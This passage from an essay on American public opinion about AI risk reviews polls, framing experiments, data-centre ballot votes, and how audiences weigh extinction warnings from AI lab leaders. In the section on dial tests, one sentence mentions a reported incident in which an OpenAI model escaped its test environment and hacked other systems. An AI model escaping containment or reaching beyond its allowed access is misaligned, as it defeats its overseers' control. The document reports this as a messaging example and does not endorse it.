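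Familiarity may therefore make people less afraid of everyday AI but no less afraid of a catastrophe, as the distinction between unknown risk and dread risk would suggest. Testing this would require an experiment that randomly assigned people to use AI for some months.

### Countries that welcome AI

Americans are more worried about AI than people in many of the 24 other countries Pew surveyed, according to Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*. In 2025, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans.

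These differences existed before ChatGPT. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed a Pew survey of 32,330 adults in 20 economies from December 2019 to March 2020. The share who called AI a good thing for society ranged from 43.4 percent in one economy to 84.5 percent in another. (These figures leave out people who said "both", "neither" or "don't know".)

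AI is just as new and hard to understand in Seoul as in Chicago, so the technology alone can't explain such a gap. A theory based on dread and unknown risk could still be right, because it concerns how people perceive a hazard, but it would have to explain why the perceptions differ. Rice and Wu found that awareness and trust in institutions correlated fairly consistently with opinion of AI across economies. People in some countries are also more reluctant to criticise in surveys, which could explain some of the gap.

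But country accounted for only 5 to 7 percent of the variation in individual answers, because people within each country disagree so much. Some fears are also widely shared, such as the fear of AI judges in Dong and colleagues' survey, which suggests that the technology and its uses do matter.

### The votes on data centres

Besides answering polls, some Americans voted on data centres in local ballot measures on 3 November 2026. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, counted 41 such measures and found that voters sided with limits in 40 of them. They approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centres, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement for certain developments. Mahoney (2026) reports in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject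 Projects* that 77 percent of voters opposed data centre development.

Opponents of data centres had many reasons, which ballots don't record. An organiser in northern Florida told Mahoney that people on their doorsteps kept bringing up utility bills. Others objected to pollution and water use, or wanted more say in what companies build near Black and Latino neighbourhoods. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) also lists land use, local control and the speed of AI construction. In *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026), an activist in El Paso says rural Texans resented officials who closed schools while giving billions to data centres.

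Campaigners can win a vote to ban data centers without arguing about AI. Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure* reports that 88 percent of voters in Monterey Park approved an earlier ban, presented as a way to protect air, drinking water, public health and utility rates.

Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* suggests that opponents' main concerns are local. When Gallup asked opponents for their reasons in April 2026, half mentioned the centres' use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned costs. Most of the remaining answers were worries about AI itself.

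Concern about AI may still contribute more to opposition to data centres than people's stated reasons suggest. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57 percent preferred banning local data centres to allowing them with no AI rules. Support for the ban fell to 38 percent when the alternative included rules on safety, transparency and job protection. Those rules wouldn't save water or lower electricity bills, so some voters were apparently concerned about AI itself, although others may just have preferred the option that sounded more responsible.

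The towns that voted were not typical of the country. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, so many votes took place where opponents had already organised. A nationwide vote would probably have been closer. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked a national sample about new data centres in their area, 49 percent were opposed, 21 percent in favour and 30 percent neutral.

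## Experiments that change what the warning says

Since 2021, several teams have run survey experiments to find out what a particular warning adds to public fear. They change what a text about AI says while leaving the speaker out or keeping the speaker the same, so other experiments are needed to test whether a warning works differently when it comes from a lab leader. Most of the longer texts changed what people believed about AI. They changed opinions about regulation much less, and it is unclear how many readers would act on them.

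### Articles about benefits and risks

Very short messages have little effect on support for AI. Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, gave some Americans one sentence about AI's promise and others one sentence about its dangers, including the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 58 percent among people who read neither, 59 percent after the hopeful sentence and 55 percent after the alarming one.

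Whole articles have a larger effect. In May 2024, another team recruited 3,165 Americans who matched the census on age, sex, education, region and race. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. A second group read an article of similar length that predicted harm in the same areas, for instance that students might stop learning to write. The control group read only a one-sentence definition of AI.

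Everyone then answered questions on seven-point scales. The risk article lowered people's rating of AI's future effects by 0.80 points, while the benefit article raised it by 0.40. The risk article raised support for federal regulation by only 0.21 points, and the benefit article did not reduce it. The risk article also made people slightly more inclined to think that science in general replaces old problems with new ones.

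These figures may be a little high. The researchers removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but the control group had no article to read. The remaining article readers were therefore probably more careful, on average, than the control group, a difference that random assignment is supposed to prevent.

Beliefs also moved more than policy views in an experiment on AI and the environment. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta analysed answers from 2,142 Americans, having registered their predictions in advance. Some participants read a paragraph saying that AI could cut energy use in buildings by about 8 percent by 2050, and by 40 percent if combined with other policies. Others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland, and a control group read nothing.

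Participants answered on scales from −100 to 100. Without any text, they rated AI's effect on the environment at 8.5, or slightly positive. The favourable paragraph raised this rating by 20.5 points and the unfavourable one lowered it by 29.4. The unfavourable paragraph raised support for stricter environmental regulation of AI companies by only 5.4 points. If it had no effect, chance would produce an increase at least that large about 3 percent of the time. Most researchers also count decreases of that size, which doubles the figure to just over the customary limit of 5 percent, so even this small effect is uncertain.

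The unfavourable text also affected opinions on matters it did not mention. People who read about electricity use rated AI's effect on humanity 10.5 points lower. They also said they would use chatbots less, although they were about as willing as the control group to buy an AI thermostat. The favourable text did not improve people's view of AI's effect on humanity. Brodeur and colleagues point out that the two texts weren't exact opposites, since one was about buildings and the other about AI in general. The difference therefore does not show that bad news about AI always affects opinions on other matters more than good news does. Half of the texts credited a scientist and half credited a news article, but the source made almost no difference.

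The two experiments had similar results when measured on a common scale. The risk texts shifted beliefs about AI's effects by 13 percent of the scale's length in one experiment and 15 percent in the other, but shifted support for regulation by only about 3 percent in both. Support shifted less partly because the belief questions asked about almost exactly what the texts had just said, and partly because many people already want AI regulated, which leaves less room for an article to persuade them.

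Workers have often asked for rules to protect their livelihoods, but news about jobs had only modest effects on support for regulation, on average, in an experiment by Heinrich and Witko (2025), *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*. Participants read news about how technology would affect either routine work or white-collar work. Heinrich and Witko expected them to favour regulation more than a placebo group did, especially when the news concerned their own kind of job. People who knew more about technology responded strongly to the text about AI, as predicted. They may have found the threat more believable, but they also differ from others in education and occupation, and either could be the real reason.

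### Fear, hope and the sense that something can be done

The lab leaders' 2023 statement warned of a danger without proposing a remedy. To test whether that kind of warning works better than a more hopeful one, a graduate student randomly divided about 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article saying that future AI might cause a catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The fearful version covered only the risks, the hopeful version stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed version moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read no article.

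The fearful article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one. On a seven-point scale, the share who called the risk "extremely high" was 2 percent in the control group and 9 percent among readers of the fearful article. Those readers were a third as likely as the control group to call it "extremely low". But readers found the fearful article less credible, which probably weakened its effect.

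Compared with the control group, readers of all three articles showed more support for having a federal agency regulate AI, much as one already approves medicines. The hopeful article raised support slightly more than the others, but chance could explain the difference. Its readers were more likely to believe that regulation would work, and people who believed that were more likely to want it. The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in AI development more than the other two did.

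The experiment doesn't prove that hope itself was responsible, because the hopeful article also contained information about solutions that the fearful one left out. The student also wrote only one article for each tone and tested many outcomes without firm predictions, so a few of the results are probably due to chance. Still, the distinction between wanting a pause and wanting an agency makes sense. A frightened person has reason to want AI development stopped, but may see little point in a regulator they expect to fail.

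FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) similarly advises campaigners to avoid stories in which harm seems inevitable and to explain how people can design AI differently. The institute based its recommendations on interviews, group discussions and survey experiments, with a sample of 8,255 American adults according to its *Methods Supplement* (2026). However, *How scientific consensus messaging promotes public support* (2026) describes two preregistered experiments in which messages about agreement among scientists indirectly raised support for AI research, partly by making people more hopeful. A hopeful message may therefore work against campaigners who want less AI, not just safer AI.

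### Whether extinction warnings crowd out present harms

Critics of the extinction warnings often object that the warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The objection contains two separate claims. One is that people who worry about extinction will worry less about biased algorithms or lost jobs. The other is that governments, funders and journalists will spend their limited time and money on the wrong problem.

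*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) describes three experiments, with 10,800 people in total, that tested whether such narratives distract individuals. The first included 3,000 Americans in February 2024, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons that May, and the third 4,800 Americans in June. Participants in the main groups each saw five headlines with short introductions, about either AI as a catastrophic threat, its present harms such as bias and misinformation, or its benefits. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

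The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. Ratings of present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the rise in the third could easily be due to chance. If worry about one danger displaced worry about another, ratings of present harms should have fallen.

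The second experiment gave the critics some support. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. That difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance in a single test, but it fell just short of the usual standard for significance after Hoes and Gilardi adjusted for the 69 predictions they had registered across the three experiments. With that many tests, about three would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

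The drop did not recur in the third experiment. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.11 points higher. The reported significance level implies that the true effect plausibly lies between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. This range rules out a drop as large as the one in the second experiment, at least among Americans. Half of the second sample was British and none of the third was, so a difference between the countries could also explain the conflicting results.

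Even people who had just read about catastrophe considered present harms more likely than existential ones. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, which probably made extinction seem remote, as it may have in GovAI's 2018 survey. People rated the impact of the two kinds of harm about equally, which would be surprising if they took extinction literally.

Hoes's results make it hard to argue that extinction headlines cause individual readers to stop caring about bias. But some readers conclude too much from these experiments. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, for example, takes them to show that the claim of distraction is untrue. Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the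 expense of present ones.

These experiments don't settle the claim about institutions. Even if voters can worry about two dangers at once, a parliamentary committee has limited time, and an afternoon hearing on extinction uses time that could have gone to one on biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on describing AI in human terms, concludes that the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain unresolved. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

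Even if institutions did neglect present harms, the extinction warnings may not have been the cause. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests that the success of ChatGPT led to both the warnings and the investment in AI, which is a simpler explanation than the claim that the warnings increased hype and investment. The paper accepts that some distraction from present harms is possible, for example when warnings are very abstract and play down those harms, or when technology executives resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

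### Why people can believe a warning and not act on it

Other recent studies confirm that alarming texts can raise concern within minutes. *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports a study of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia in which reading any of several stories about harm increased concern about AI.

In early 2026, Hou, Hao and colleagues compared five sets of reading material in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analyzing data from 815 Americans who had passed a reading test. Four sets were neutral explanations of language models or recommendation systems. Two of these used humanlike language, such as saying that models "think", and two avoided it. Ninety-seven people read the fifth set, called "Doomsday", which contained excerpts from articles about severe dangers and compared AI's power to that of nuclear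 weapons.

The Doomsday articles substantially changed people's answers to questions about subjects such as losing control of AI and its effect on society. Humanlike wording had little or no immediate effect. Dong and colleagues had suggested that people fear AI partly because they compare it with humans, but merely describing a machine as if it were a person does not seem to prompt that fear. Hou and colleagues included the Doomsday articles mainly to check that one session could change views at all. Because those articles differed from the others in many ways, the experiment cannot show which part of them alarmed people.

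Yet campaigners who compare messages keep finding that extinction is a poor theme. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which would make the participant most likely, and which least likely, to take action such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

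Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and those about children also did well. Messages about existential risk scored lowest overall and lowest or second lowest in most groups, but ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that run campaigns or try to influence policy, but they consider extinction a real danger and had no obvious reason to want those messages to do badly.

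These results are consistent with the experiments in which extinction warnings raised concern. In a hypothetical example, 10 percent of people who read no message about AI would sign a petition for stricter rules, compared with 14 percent after a message about extinction, 18 percent after one about children and 20 percent after one about jobs. The extinction message raises support by 4 points but still ranks last of the three. Trippenbach and colleagues did not include a group that read nothing, so they could not tell a weak message from one that reduces support.

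People may also believe a warning without acting on it. A woman who reads that AI could end humanity may raise her estimate of that danger but do nothing, because she cannot see how a letter to her senator would help. If she reads instead that a chatbot harmed a teenager, that estimate may not change, but she knows what she wants the company to do. The extinction message would therefore seem more effective than the chatbot story in a survey about belief, but less effective in a survey about action.

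Trippenbach and colleagues offer a more psychological explanation, which is that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers they can't connect with their own lives. Psychologists have studied all three tendencies in other settings, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for any of them in the case of AI. The four-group experiment provides some evidence against the first tendency. Its fearful article reminded people of death quite bluntly, and they became more worried and slightly more willing to read and talk about AI's risks.

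People may also be poor judges of what would motivate them. They ranked jobs as the most motivating theme, but Heinrich and Witko found that news about jobs only modestly increased support for regulation among people who read it. Trippenbach and colleagues saw a possible reason in their focus groups, where participants cared deeply about jobs but seldom connected the threat with politics. Many thought retraining was their own responsibility.

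A preregistered British trial from March 2026 supports the finding that extinction is a weak theme for mobilising people. According to the blog post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about various harms from AI, then measured their willingness to act. Human extinction was the least mobilising, with a score of 14 out of 100. The post adds that PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew only about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026. The size of one protest is weak evidence, since few causes draw large crowds and nobody knows how many people would have marched about AI and jobs. The trial also measured only what people said they would do, and promising to write to a politician takes less effort than writing to one.

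One way around the problem may be to mention extinction later. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes focus groups held in July and August 2026 in which people registered their reactions to messages about AI risk. The most successful argument for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs, data centres and harm to children, then described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others, and only then turned to future catastrophe. Engagious says this worked with liberal and conservative men and women. However, focus groups are small and these were not a randomised experiment, so nobody knows whether the order mattered or people simply liked the opening.

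### An audience at Harvard

An evening event gives people much more time with an argument than a survey does. On 11 March 2026, about 180 people attended a public talk at Harvard University on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Nate Soares, who co-wrote it, spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, helping him develop his case and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

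Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared answers from 89 people who completed surveys before and after the event. Respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people gave a higher estimate after the event, six gave a lower one and 54 gave the same one. Agreement with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement rose from 93 to 96 percent.

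People who had heard less about the subject changed their estimates more.

| Heard the arguments before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered their estimate | Average change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

(The remaining person had heard nothing.) The fall among experts comes from just two people.

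We can learn little about the public from this audience, because people who attend an evening talk with that title are already interested. Their average estimate before the talk was about three times the 16.2 percent that AI researchers gave in answer to a similar question in 2023. In a national poll that July, 70 percent of American voters agreed with the Center's statement, compared with 93 percent at Harvard.

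The study also had no control group, so some of the change may come from newcomers repeating the last strong opinion they had heard, or from people wanting to seem persuaded, though the survey was anonymous. Forty people answered only the first survey. If they left because the talk annoyed them, the average change would look too large. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection, the possible social pressure and the limits of a single event.

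Still, the pattern in the table is more informative than the average. All the groups began with similar estimates, so a lower starting point doesn't explain why the newcomers' estimates moved further. The arguments were new to them, whereas people who had heard a lot had presumably already made up their minds.

### One reading and years of news

Few of these experiments checked how long their effects lasted. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes one that did. Workers read expert commentary on AI's possible effects on society, and when the researchers asked again days later, the workers' opinions on the use of AI in government had shifted significantly, even when the commentary contradicted what they had believed. That is encouraging for anyone who hopes to inform the public, but the follow-up came only days later, and three and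 a half years have passed since the lab leaders' statement.

An experiment can also make a warning look weaker than it is, since most participants have probably heard similar ones before. If newcomers respond most, as they did at Harvard, the first warnings in 2023 may have changed opinion more than any later experiment can detect. Hou and colleagues found that reading humanlike language once had almost no effect, but they leave open the possibility that repeated exposure changes people's views gradually. Experiments can also overstate a warning's effect, because many participants would never have opened the article otherwise.

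The effects of repeated warnings don't simply add up. Five catastrophe headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If every set of five had the same lasting effect, 16 sets, or 80 headlines, would take a reader from the bottom of the scale to the top. Anyone who has followed AI closely since 2023 has seen far more than that. Yet YouGov found that between 2023 and 2026, concern about AI ending humanity hardly changed among American conservatives, while it rose by 19 points among liberals. The effects of single warnings must therefore fade, overlap or be countered by opposing messages, perhaps to different degrees in different groups. To find out, researchers could send a random half of their participants a warning every week for a year, then question everyone again some months after the last one.

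## How people judge a warning from someone with a stake

When Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed the extinction statement in 2023, they were warning the public about a technology that their own companies were selling. Some people will think that executives who frighten their own customers must mean what they say. Others will suspect that they want something, such as rules that keep smaller rivals out, or free publicity that makes their products seem powerful. Psychologists found evidence for the trusting reaction decades ago, and a well-known economic theory supports the suspicious one. Researchers know much less about which reaction lab leaders get.

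### Statements against interest

A statement against interest is a claim that appears to harm the person making it, so listeners may find it more believable. American judges use the same reasoning. They usually exclude hearsay, but they can admit an absent witness's out-of-court statement if it exposed the witness to prosecution or financial loss, because people seldom invent things that hurt them.

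Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams tested the idea in *On Increasing the Persuasiveness of a Low Prestige Communicator* (1966). Participants read a newspaper interview in which either an invented career criminal or a respected prosecutor argued for stricter or more lenient courts. The criminal was about as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stricter courts, but when he argued for leniency, opinion moved slightly the other way.

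Napolitano had nothing obvious to gain from stricter courts. It is less clear whether a lab leader gains from a warning, which might scare customers away but might also convince investors that the product is extraordinary.

In *Causal Inferences About Communicators and Their Effect on Opinion Change* (1978), Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken had students read a political candidate's speech attacking a company for polluting a river. All the students read the same speech, but some learned that the candidate had a business background or was addressing supporters of the company, while others learned that he was an environmentalist or was addressing environmentalists. Students found him less biased and more persuasive when his background or audience had led them to expect a different speech.

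Eagly and colleagues distinguished two suspicions that listeners may have about a speaker. They may suspect knowledge bias, meaning that his background has distorted his view of the facts, or reporting bias, meaning that he knows the facts but is shading them to suit his purpose. Defenders of the lab leaders usually argue that the leaders are sincere, which answers only the suspicion of reporting bias. The founders of AI companies tend to have believed very early that AI would be enormously powerful, and they could be honest and still overestimate it.

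The 1978 result also implies that a warning is less persuasive once people expect it. Few Americans in early 2023 would have expected the head of an AI company to talk about human extinction. By 2026 the same remark no longer surprised people who followed the news.

Politicians can benefit from the same effect. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024) cites a 2017 study in which Adam Berinsky found that people were more likely to drop a false rumour when the correction came from an unlikely partisan source. It compares this to the head of a fossil fuel company correcting misinformation about climate change, which is about the closest case in the older research to a lab leader warning about AI. The 2024 study itself put warning labels on false information and varied the source they were credited to. Labels credited to an AI reduced trust in the false information the most, but they had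 no advantage among people who already trusted news organisations, so the most effective source may depend on the audience.

Distrust of the speaker may also fade. In 1951, Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss gave students articles on subjects such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic submarine, and credited them either to a trusted source, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, or to a distrusted one, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. The trusted sources changed more minds at first, but the gap had disappeared four weeks later. *Do You Trust ChatGPT?* (2023) attributes this "sleeper effect" to people forgetting where they read something. Later researchers could reproduce it only under particular conditions. If it applies here, someone who dismisses Altman's warning today could vaguely remember next month that experts say AI is dangerous.

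### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle, who had worked at the US Federal Trade Commission, described a coalition that helps some regulations last. Many towns in the American South banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, profited from it because their legal competitors had to close one day a week. Even if the two groups never met, the Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason for the law, and the bootleggers had money to spend on keeping it.

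In the case of AI, the researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe are the Baptists, and the big companies are the bootleggers. The companies' motive would be regulatory capture, which critics also suspected when Facebook asked for rules. Suppose a licence to train large models costs $20 million a year in tests, lawyers and paperwork. A company with revenue of $20 billion would spend a thousandth of it on the licence, while a start-up with revenue of $40 million would spend half and probably give up. The large company might then be happy to pay, even if it thought the tests were pointless.

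The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen made this comparison in June 2023. He argued that the heads of some AI companies stood to make more money if regulation protected them from start-ups and open-source software. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) cites an interview from that October in which Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research group, accused large technology companies of lying about the danger of extinction. The same month, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of massive corporate lobbying. Two years later, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

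Critics on the left often accuse AI companies of talking about extinction to advertise their products and to distract from the harm those products already do. The journalist Garrison Lovely wrote in The Obsolete Newsletter in 2024 that Senator Ted Cruz and JD Vance had also made versions of this accusation.

The accusers have interests of their own. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, Meta was giving away models that licensing might have restricted, and Sacks was defending an administration that wanted less regulation. These interests don't make them wrong, but anyone who discounts Altman's warnings because of his job should discount their accusations too.

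The companies usually reply that they have asked for rules that would apply to themselves. The licences Altman proposed would have been less strict for small companies. He also told the Senate that he owned no shares in OpenAI, although people can want a company to succeed without owning part of it. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of LeCun's comments. Amodei answered Sacks's criticism in October 2025 by saying that harming start-ups would make no sense because they are among Anthropic's most important customers. He added that the Californian bill Anthropic had endorsed exempted smaller companies.

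Lovely's defence rests on what other executives have said. If talking about extinction were good for business, the leaders of the biggest technology companies should do it often. Lovely reviewed their public statements and found that only Elon Musk had explicitly called AI an existential risk. In 2016, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid. Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought it was overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, compared AI to a microwave oven. Sundar Pichai of Google came closest to Musk when he told an interviewer in 2023 that humanity might at some point lose control of the technology.

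Lovely also points to the timing. Altman's line about the greatest threat to humanity, which Senator Blumenthal quoted to him in 2023, dates from February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI was founded. Altman has sounded more cheerful as the company has grown, whereas we would expect someone using fear to sell a product to sound more alarmed.

That argument is stronger against the charge of capture than against that of advertising. Nvidia and Amazon could raise money easily, but a young laboratory needed investors and talented engineers to believe that it was building something momentous. One reader replied to Lovely that Altman's record is what one would expect from someone who played up the danger while he needed support and stopped mentioning it when it became inconvenient. Lovely largely accepted that this was possible, but guessed that Altman had believed what he wrote in 2015.

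OpenAI's opposition to California's SB 1047 complicates both the view that it sought regulation to burden smaller rivals and the view that it sincerely wanted safety rules. The bill covered only developers of the largest models, so a company that simply wanted to burden start-ups had no reason to support it, while a company that sincerely wanted safety rules had some reason to. The simplest reading is that OpenAI, like most companies, wanted rules it could accept, and wanted them to be federal.

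### What a suspicious listener should conclude

Both reactions follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence. If D is the claim that AI is dangerous and W is the event that a lab leader gives a warning, then

P(D given W) = P(W given D) × P(D) / [P(W given D) × P(D) + P(W given not D) × P(not D)]

where P means probability. The formula is easier to follow with whole numbers. Take a woman who thinks there is a 20 percent chance that AI is dangerous. She can picture 100 possible worlds, with AI dangerous in 20 of them and safe in the other 80. She believes that a lab leader would warn the public 80 percent of the time if AI were dangerous, which makes 16 of the 20 dangerous worlds.

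How much the warning changes her belief then depends on how often she thinks he would give it if AI were safe. If she suspects he wants publicity or favourable rules, she might say 60 percent of the time, or in 48 of the 80 safe worlds. He then gives a warning in 64 worlds, and AI is dangerous in 16 of them, so her belief that AI is dangerous rises only from 20 to 25 percent. If she thinks a warning would hurt him so much that he would give a false one only 10 percent of the time, he gives it in 8 safe worlds. AI is then dangerous in 16 of the 24 worlds with a warning, and her belief rises to 67 percent.

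| Chance that he would warn if AI were safe | Her belief after a warning | Her belief if he says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 5% |
| 60% | 25% | 11% |
| 80% | 20% | 20% |

In the bottom row, he is equally likely to warn whether or not AI is safe, so she learns nothing from what he does. If she thought he was more likely to warn when AI was safe, say 95 percent of the time, his warning would lower her belief to 17 percent.

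These percentages are invented, and few people make such calculations. But the example shows that two sensible people can start with the same opinion of AI, hear the same sentence from Amodei and end up more than 40 points apart because they have different opinions of him. The same reasoning explains why Joe Napolitano persuaded people when he asked for stricter courts. Readers presumably saw no reason for him to say so unless he believed it.

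A warning from several leaders should count for more than a warning from one, but only if their reasons for speaking are independent. Three independent warnings, each with the suspicious listener's 60 percent, would raise her belief from 20 to 37 percent. If all three leaders are chasing the same investors and want the same licensing law, she learns very little from the second and third. She would learn more from a speaker without that motive, such as Yoshua Bengio, who signed the statement and doesn't run one of these companies. But a scientist can also have a reputation at stake.

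The calculation also depends on the kind of statement. A bare warning may put off customers and give lawyers something to quote. A request for licensing could easily benefit a company that can afford the licence. A call for everyone to slow down is more of a sacrifice for a company that is ahead, but it helps one that is behind. Paul Berg and the other biologists of 1974 gave stronger evidence of sincerity than any of these statements when they stopped their own experiments, because scientists who only wanted attention would have been much less likely to do that.

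### What people think of the companies' motives

Americans lean towards suspicion when pollsters ask directly about AI companies' motives for proposing regulation. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,690 adults, in which 43 percent said the regulations AI companies had proposed for their own industry were mainly meant to benefit the companies. Only 9 percent said the proposals were mainly meant to protect the public, 15 percent said the two motives were equally strong, and 33 percent didn't know enough to say.

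The cynical option included a reason, that the companies were shaping the rules in their own favour, which some people may not have thought of until they read it. The question was also about proposed rules, not warnings. A person could believe that Amodei is truly frightened of AI and still think that the rules his company proposes are written to favour it.

Suspicion of AI companies doesn't seem to stop people from supporting regulation. In the same survey, 89 percent wanted companies to publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems, so at least 32 percent must have wanted that rule while thinking that the industry's own proposals were self-serving. Some may want the rule because they distrust the companies. If so, a warning that made lab leaders look untrustworthy could increase support for regulating their companies.

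Verasight polled Americans during a public dispute between Anthropic and the US government over the safety of a new model. *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that 30 percent trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, and 14 percent trusted Anthropic more. Most people said they weren't familiar enough with the matter to have an opinion.

Young adults are hardly more trusting of individual executives. In August 2026 CNBC published a poll asking Americans aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted each of nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot's *These are the tech CEOs young people trust most and least* (2026) gives these results for seven of them, beside what each had said about the dangers of AI.

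| Leader | Share who trust him | Public position on extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | 35% | Said in 2023 that he was not worried about human-level AI |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 31% | Warned of it, later sounded more optimistic |
| Elon Musk, xAI | 30% | Has warned of it for over a decade |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | 29% | Dismissive |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | 26% | Has mentioned loss of control |
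| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 24% | Warns of it often |
| Alex Karp, Palantir | 19% | Not among the leaders Lovely covered |

If warning the public earned people's trust, Amodei ought to be near the top of this list. He is behind Zuckerberg, who has spent years playing the danger down. But the comparison is unfair to Amodei in one way. Internet Info Agency's *Survey* (2026), which appears to describe the same poll of 1,088 people, gives distrust of 65 percent for Nadella and 81 percent for Karp. Those figures and the shares who trust them add up to 100, so people who had never heard of an executive apparently still had to choose, and many probably chose distrust. Amodei is much less famous than Zuckerberg. (Gaps of a point or two, such as those between Altman, Musk and Zuckerberg, mean nothing in a poll of this size.)

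The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigns against the power of big technology companies, published a national poll from June 2025 in which 14 percent had a favourable opinion of Sam Altman, 50 percent had an unfavourable one, and 36 percent were not sure. The last figure gives a rough idea of how many people had no view of the industry's best-known person, two years after he testified to the Senate. For them, a warning from Altman may be no different from a warning by any other businessman.

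People tend to prefer advice on AI from those who have no product to sell. In Bryson Gillette's survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025), the sources that Americans trusted for guidance on AI safety included university researchers, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five trusted nobody. People who scored low on the survey's quiz about AI were more likely to rely on AI companies. Working in the field may itself reduce trust, whoever the employer is. ScienceBlog's *Americans Trust AI Scientists Less Than Climate Experts* reports that Americans rated AI scientists worse on bias than scientists in other fields, and that this scepticism barely changed between 2024 and 2025.

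### Why some people rejected the extinction statement

Rethink Priorities polled American adults on 2 and 3 June 2023, days after the Center for AI Safety released its statement, and found that 59 percent agreed with it and 26 percent disagreed. In a 2024 survey of 273 Harvard undergraduates, cited by Kestin and Soares, only about 40 percent agreed, even though the students were well educated and lived near many AI researchers.

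For *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, Rethink Priorities asked a new sample whether they agreed with the statement. Thirty-one percent disagreed, and the researchers sorted their reasons into themes. An answer could contain more than one theme.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
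| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
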